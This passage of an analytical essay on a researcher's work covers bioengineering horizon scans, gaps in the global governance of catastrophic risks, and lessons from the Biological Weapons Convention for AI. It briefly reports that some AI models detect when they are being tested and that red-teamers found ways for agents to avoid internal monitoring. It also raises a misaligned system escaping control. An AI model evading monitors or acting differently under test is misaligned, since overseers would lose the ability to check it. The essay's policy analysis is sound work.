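| After 10 years | Adaptable platforms for vaccines and diagnosis in pandemics | Pig organs for human patients; malicious use of neurochemistry |

In 2017 each participant proposed two to five issues. The organisers wanted them all at about the same level of detail. In their example, from the bird flu dispute, "dual-use research" would be too broad and a single symposium on it too narrow, but changes in how governments regulate such experiments would be about right. Participants then scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, which combined plausibility, novelty and possible effect on society over roughly the next 20 years.

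Some people give high scores to everything. To correct for this, the organisers subtracted each person's average from their scores and divided the result by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. A 700 from someone who usually gives 400 therefore counts for more than a 700 from someone who usually gives 650. The organisers averaged the adjusted scores to make a shortlist, and participants could keep an issue that was about to be dropped.

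Two or three people, usually not specialists in the subject, then looked into each shortlisted issue before the workshop. At the workshop, the whole group discussed each issue and scored them all again in private. Wintle and colleagues published the top 20 issues unranked because their scores were so close.

The 2020 scan kept most of this procedure and added some protection against deference. At the workshop, whoever had proposed an issue had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken, and two participants had the job of arguing against the prevailing view. The organisers also secretly asked two others to propose more speculative issues, as devil's advocates. Those two supplied four of the final 20 issues, compared with about one expected from two ordinary participants. This suggests that experts hold back their stranger ideas unless asked for them.

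Discussion seems to have changed the rankings a lot. Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the eventual top five. Some of the movement might have come from a change in the group, because 13 of the 38 participants could not attend the discussion. Where participants did change their minds, the new rankings were not necessarily better.

### What the wider panel changed

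The two lists overlap on gene drives, replacement organs, medicines made outside the large drug companies and vaccines grown in plants, but are otherwise quite different. The 2020 list by Kemp and colleagues has more about climate change, including crops for a hotter world and plants or microbes that capture more carbon. It also has more about money and power, including the influence of rich donors on research and the use of DNA databases by states and police forces. The Nagoya Protocol, which is close to Rhodes's own research, appears only on the earlier list.

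The new panel may partly explain the change from 2017, but the organisers had also widened their definition of bioengineering, and the science had moved on. Half of the panel's members had not taken part in 2017, and it had a higher proportion of social scientists, who could be expected to ask who pays for research and who controls the data. The definition can also affect which topics are kept. In 2017, brain–machine interfaces reached the top 20 and participants voted to remove them as outside the subject, whereas a similar topic, probes that imitate nerve cells, stayed in the 2020 list.

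The new panel had members from six continents, but most still came from developed economies. The participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among those who missed the workshop, where the final scoring took place.

### How good are the scores?

Both scans derive from the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous judgements, learn what others think and then judge again. Critics say that this presents opinion as prediction and gives it false precision. Kemp and colleagues, however, cite a review of one long-running Delphi exercise on health that found it accurate on 14 of 18 issues, and say that conservation scans identified microplastics about six years before the public noticed them. In Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), which reprints the 2020 scan, Beard, Rowe and Fox call such techniques "not unproblematic" but note their good reputation for work across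 disciplines and for judgement under uncertainty. Beard has worked with Rhodes on other scans, so this assessment isn't independent.

The 2017 participants agreed only weakly. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first round with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.15. The typical correlation between two people's rankings was about 0.11. They call the agreement substantial and highly statistically significant, but 0.15 is near the bottom of the scale, and significance only means that chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. A varied panel ought to disagree, but the low agreement means that another 27 experts might well have produced a different list.

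Several of the listed issues have since materialised. Human genome editing, on the 2017 list for the next five years, made international news a year later. Better photosynthesis was another near-term issue, and a 2018 field study found that plants engineered for it grew about 20% more biomass. Pandemic platforms were listed as more than ten years away, but by May 2020 developers were adapting platforms built for influenza, SARS and Ebola to make Covid-19 vaccines. The 2020 panel also put pig organs more than ten years away, but surgeons in Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig's heart into a patient in January 2022. Protein design developed roughly when expected, and work on it received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

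The experts were better at identifying issues than at predicting when they would arise, and in the pandemic and pig-organ cases they expected developments later than they came. If the purpose is to prepare, that is worse than expecting them too early. The successes were also easier to achieve than they look. "Human genome editing" is so broad that almost any news would have counted, and neither panel said what would count as a miss. A fairer test would check whether low-scoring issues came true less often than top-scoring ones. Somebody could do this for the 2020 scan, because Kemp and colleagues published their anonymous score sheets.

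A danger's absence from either list is no reason to worry less about it, because participants scored novelty and well-known dangers tended to drop out. Wintle and colleagues, for example, left off extreme risks from small malicious groups with growing access to resources as too familiar. They stress that their list doesn't show what they consider most important.

The scans help a little with the problem of combinations. The 2017 list included the danger that someone might tamper with digital DNA sequences in an automated laboratory, so that researchers unknowingly make something harmful. A biologist or computer security expert working alone might easily miss that. But spotting a general type of combination is much easier than telling a particular scientist which other project to worry about.

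The lists also point to weaknesses in the early review that Rhodes wants. Commercial "cloud labs" carry out experiments to order and may never ask what they are for, so the people doing the work can't judge its purpose. Review at the funding stage depends on the funder. Private donors may support research without the oversight that comes with public money, and funders may have interests of their own. DARPA, the US military research agency, provided almost 60% of American funding for synthetic biology in 2014, and Wintle and colleagues warn that defensive research can alarm rivals and encourage the capabilities it is meant to counter.

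The 2017 scan left out policymakers, who are needed to act on the results. Rhodes helped to organise a later exercise that included them. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) describes how 41 experts from universities, government and industry cut 450 research questions to 80. She also co-authored *Informing management of lockdowns and a phased return to normality* (Sutherland, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020), which listed 275 ways to reduce coronavirus transmission. The list had grown to 519 by the time *A solution scan of societal options to reduce transmission and spread* (Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) was published. The 2020 report included a warning that listing an option did not mean recommending it, so governments still had to work out which options were effective, affordable and fair.

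## Governing AI and other global catastrophic risks

Horizon scans look for risks that a technology might create. At CSER, Rhodes also studied risks from how states govern technology. *Risks and risk management in systems of international governance* (Rhodes, 2018) treats international governance as something that can both manage catastrophic risks and add to them. An AI-generated abstract of the paper lists geopolitical tensions, uncoordinated action and inadequate funding among the causes. She had lectured on the subject at UCLA's Garrick Institute, where, according to CSER, she outlined the challenges of governing biological weapons.

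Poor governance can fail to reduce a danger, or it can make the danger worse. The BWC has no inspectors, so violators can carry on unnoticed, but the treaty doesn't give them new weapons. The bargaining over influenza samples was worse than having no rule, because a claim of ownership delayed work on vaccines. Rhodes's writing on AI is mostly about missing rules, so it concerns dangers that governance fails to reduce, not ones it makes worse.

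From 2016 to 2020 she managed CSER's research programme Managing Extreme Technological Risk. The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists a grant of $2,744,668 for the programme's first three years, with the philosopher Huw Price as director. According to CSER, the programme's hypothesis was that researchers from many fields, working in one centre with links to technologists and policymakers, would find new approaches to such risks. Its output ranged from the 2017 bioengineering scan to papers on decision theory. Rhodes also co-authored a bibliography of existential risk research that is kept up to date through crowdsourcing and machine learning.

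She later edited a book about the programme, also called *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (2024). She wrote the introduction and a chapter on responsibility for biological risk, while Haydn Belfield, a CSER colleague, wrote the chapter on the AI community. Her most detailed published work on AI is therefore a few pages she wrote with Luke Kemp in 2019.

### Mapping ten problems

Rhodes and Kemp wrote *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, to find out which international rules cover each catastrophic risk and where there are none. They examined eight hazards (direct threats) and two drivers (conditions that make societies more vulnerable). They took the drivers from a list of factors that contributed to the collapse of past civilisations, leaving out those they had already covered and those too theoretical to examine.

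They treated the rules for each problem as a regime complex, the set of separate institutions and agreements that address the same international issue. Space agencies and scientists do most of the work of governing asteroid risk, for example, so a study of treaties alone would miss it. For each problem, they listed what the institutions cover and miss, and what needs attention.

| Problem | What existed in 2019 | Main gaps |
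|---|---|---|
| AI | Voluntary principles, expert groups, campaigns | No law on HLMI, no effective rules on autonomous weapons or cyberwarfare |
| Asteroid impact | Good monitoring and warning | Preparing for an impact |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical warfare | Broad treaties and health bodies | BWC verification and science review, national response capacity |
| Climate change | UN climate treaties, many other initiatives | Tipping points, fossil fuel supply |
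| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding moratorium | Binding rules on research and use |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight work | An established way to identify them |
| Nuclear warfare | Many treaties, safeguards on nuclear material | Response after a war |
| Super-volcanic eruptions | Networks of scientists | A global body with a mandate |
| Inequality (driver) | Exchange of tax information, clauses in other treaties | Any direct governance |
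| Ecological collapse (driver) | Thousands of agreements | Nitrogen, phosphorus, aerosols, fresh water |

States don't give the most attention to the most likely dangers. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates that a super-volcano erupts about once in 17,000 years, while a globally catastrophic asteroid hits Earth once in several hundred thousand. Yet there is a UN committee for asteroids and only networks of scientists for super-volcanoes.

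The number of rules is also a poor guide to how well they work. Climate change has one of the densest sets of institutions in the table, yet in 2019 emissions were still on course for dangerous warming. The ozone treaties succeeded, which Rhodes and Kemp attribute largely to strong enforcement and to restrictions on trading ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the agreement. So a new treaty to fill a gap is only worth much if it has some such mechanism. The gaps are the judgement of these two researchers, who call their maps representative, not exhaustive.

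The report makes five recommendations, mostly for further research:

- identify policies that address several risks at once
- study how drivers and hazards interact, including the points at which gradual damage becomes a collapse
- explore tail risk treaties
- examine where work on one risk helps or hinders work on another, with a coordinating body for the UN system if the conflicts are serious
- build up the UN's capacity for foresight and oversight

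A tail risk treaty is a proposed agreement whose obligations rise quickly when early warning signs of catastrophe appear. Climate treaties deal mainly with average expected warming. Under a tail risk treaty, states might also agree today that if measurements show an ice sheet nearing collapse, much steeper emission cuts begin automatically. This would let states negotiate the hard part while the danger still seems remote, so they wouldn't need to convene a conference during an emergency.

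Rhodes and Kemp recommend such treaties "particularly for environmental GCRs", so applying them to AI goes further than they did. It is a natural step, and the 2024 reprint of their report refers readers to a chapter on early warning signs for AI in the same anthology for help finding suitable signals. The difficulty is choosing a sign that all states can observe and nobody can easily manipulate. Measuring an ice sheet doesn't change how it behaves, but a company that expects a high test score to trigger restrictions has a reason to avoid running the test, and some AI models can detect when they are being tested. A warning sign for AI would probably have to include things outside the developer's control, such as the size of a data centre, or come from tests run by outsiders.

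### Three AI dangers, then and now

Rhodes and Kemp acknowledge that it is debatable whether anyone can regulate AI as a class, because it is a collection of techniques and not one technology. They therefore focus on specific systems and uses that could cause a global catastrophe and that states could govern: AI-enabled cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons, and the creation of a misaligned or misused high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI is their term for a general AI system roughly equal to a human in cognitive ability. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

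On cyberwarfare, they found "essentially no governance at the international stage", with two minor exceptions. The Tallinn Manual, which explains how existing international law applies to cyberspace, is non-binding advice that only NATO members had endorsed. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group led by China and Russia, had a six-member agreement on information security. Some scholars wanted a cyberwar convention, but no negotiations were expected.

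That was a little too bleak even in 2019. In 2015 the UN General Assembly had called on states to follow voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. In July 2025 UN members agreed to create a permanent forum on the subject. But the norms are still voluntary and there is no cyberwar convention, so the main finding stands.

Their assessment of autonomous weapons is more out of date. Rhodes and Kemp wrote that states could add these weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons through an extra protocol, as they had done for blinding lasers. They thought this unlikely in the foreseeable future because the great powers were not interested, and noted that the convention could not enforce its decisions. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that governments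 meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text.

The great powers are still reluctant to accept binding rules, however. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, Russia has also resisted binding rules, and governments left open whether the text will be binding. BWC members were in a similar position in 1994, when they agreed to negotiate. Seven years later they had a draft that the United States would not accept.

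Rhodes and Kemp called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the most neglected area of international AI law and described its development as "ungoverned". Several international bodies were working on AI, but none had authority over HLMI. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, hosted an annual AI for Good summit, but its powers cover telecommunications. Dozens of organisations had published AI principles. These mostly shared vague goals such as avoiding harm, and it was unclear how far any of them applied to a catastrophe.

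Some law now exists below the global level. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments can exempt national security. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which is law. No global treaty limits who may build HLMI or on what conditions. The 2019 finding therefore still holds for international law, though "ungoverned" is no longer true of every country.

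### Can companies govern themselves?

In the absence of law, Rhodes and Kemp wrote, corporate self-governance and the work of expert communities had "filled the void". They listed the legitimacy and potential dangers of self-regulation among the issues needing attention, and cited a 2017 survey of 45 HLMI projects in 30 countries, of which only 15 were directly involved in safety research. They didn't develop this further, but one objection is that a company that decides how much risk is acceptable does so on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and earns money if it decides that the risk is small.

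Rhodes and Kemp were also connected to the arrangement they doubted, as they name their own centre, CSER, among the bodies working with DeepMind and OpenAI. Elsewhere in the report they warn that expert groups need to be open about their funding and conflicts of interest, which applies here too. They don't want to exclude companies from governance, because companies can help set standards and push states to act, but they think companies' influence may need to be limited.

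Self-regulation has since become more serious. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR and another research group also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it, as METR described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). They found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

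This is much better than a list of principles, since outsiders found a real fault and the company corrected it. But both companies chose to let the evaluators in. The developers that most need inspection are probably the least likely to invite it. The same would be true of a BWC member running a secret weapons programme if inspections were voluntary.

### Competition and the pace of technology

Companies and states also have a reason to regulate lightly because others might not regulate at all. In the 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, the host mentioned races in AI and nuclear weapons and asked about races in biology. Rhodes answered that the problem was not specific to biology, or even to military technology. She said governments want economic growth and expect new technologies to provide it, so a country that sees an advantage in regulating a technology less strictly than others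 has a very strong incentive to do so. She called this a real barrier to states acting together. Later she named AI and the life sciences as fields that governments support because they expect them to be key to growth.

Rhodes thought it might be necessary to slow the development or application of some technologies so that people have time to work out what is happening, what the risks are and how to manage them. But she said that slowing something that promises great benefits is "a difficult sell to many states".

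I think Rhodes is right about the incentive, but it is weaker in some cases than in others. A country that regulates alone gives up some growth and may get little safety in return, because a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system that starts abroad can still reach it. If all the main competitors accept the same rule, none of them falls behind and each is safer. The obstacle is that each has to believe the others are complying. Rhodes also pointed out that researchers sometimes ask for regulation because they want guidance on managing the risks, as some scientists working on gene drives had done. Companies might similarly welcome a limit that also binds their rivals.

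The ozone treaties reduced the incentive to stay out by restricting members' trade in the relevant chemicals with outsiders, so countries that didn't join lost business. Members of an AI agreement might similarly refuse to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to countries that reject it, though Rhodes and Kemp do not propose this. The comparison is limited because industry could replace ozone-depleting chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas nobody knows of a substitute for advanced AI that would bring the same economic and military gains. Refusing sales would also work poorly against a country that can make its own chips.

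### Which BWC lessons carry over?

Rhodes and Kemp treat biological weapons and AI in separate parts of their report and do not propose a BWC for AI. Rhodes's slides for British Pugwash's *Avoiding Catastrophe from Misuse of Biology* (2020) list ways to strengthen the BWC that concern biology: the support unit, the science review process, cooperation under Article X, and verification, which has a question mark beside it. What follows is an inference from this work, and Rhodes might not accept all of it.

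In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett, Gerovitch and colleagues (2024) studied agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls to draw lessons for AI, comparing their purposes, powers, structures and records of violations. The lessons include the need for robust verification and for ways to keep up with rapid technical change, the two things the BWC most obviously lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are sceptical of this whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that limits on who may have powerful AI are hard to enforce and leave control with a few actors, whose failure would affect everyone. They would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse. Rhodes and Kemp might partly agree. They regard better general preparedness as an obvious priority because it helps with several risks at once.

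The BWC's general purpose criterion, which bans a technology by the purpose it serves, suits some AI dangers but not others. It works well for misuse, because a ban on using AI to attack hospitals or power grids would cover models that nobody has built yet and wouldn't require a precise definition of AI. Rhodes and Kemp's focus on "end uses" has something in common with this approach. But the criterion would not cover a misaligned HLMI that escaped control if its developer had only peaceful purposes. To address that danger, a treaty would need to refer to what a system can do or how its developer builds and tests it, and such definitions go out of date quickly.

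The criterion also depends on agreement about which purposes are illegitimate. Kane (2022), in *Biological and chemical warfare*, notes that even the BWC has no agreed definition of a biological weapon. States still agreed that nobody should have one, perhaps because many armies saw little use for them. Armies see many uses for AI, so a ban on all its military uses would be far harder to negotiate than the BWC was.

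Verification may be easier for AI than for biology, at least while companies are training the largest models. A weapons programme can start with a few vials, but training at the frontier takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might use this. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the neural network they are working on, and the developer would keep records that let an inspector confirm how it was trained. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. Inspectors would still need access that states rarely grant, and the scheme would become less useful as developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips.

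This advantage disappears after training, because a finished model is a file that someone can copy, and inspectors can't easily tell what a person is doing with a copy. Rhodes's slides for British Pugwash quote a similar warning from biosecurity researchers, that information is replacing biological materials as the main security concern and that existing methods handle it poorly. Copied models therefore pose a problem like the one vials pose for the BWC, which is a reason to put checks on training and on access to the finished model before anyone releases it.

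Science advice is the lesson that transfers most easily to AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Rhodes gave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example of a good process and said that other fields had a big deficit. She also mentioned "mini universities", roughly a week of short updates for negotiators before talks begin. AI governance is already ahead of the BWC in science advice. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI that will report every year. That is an improvement on the climate panel's cycle of about five years, but AI can change a lot in a year. The panel will also depend on companies for much of its evidence, because they know the most about their unreleased models, whereas climate advisers can usually study the atmosphere without a company's permission.

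The last lesson is about staff and money. States kept the BWC's support unit small because they hadn't agreed on what it should do, and more staff would not have overcome the American rejection of verification in 2001 or the disputes over exports since then. But a secretariat can do useful work before there is full agreement, such as organising reviews, helping poorer governments take part and tracking promises. Rhodes and Kemp note that intergovernmental bodies are generally short of money, and that each additional forum makes it harder for countries with few diplomats to participate. Separate offices for military AI, cyberwarfare and HLMI could therefore repeat the incoherence that Rhodes found in biotechnology. Rhodes and Kemp suggest looking at whether one body for military AI could handle several of these issues together. That would save money and require fewer meetings, though it might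 not cover civilian companies building HLMI, the area where the law was weakest in 2019.
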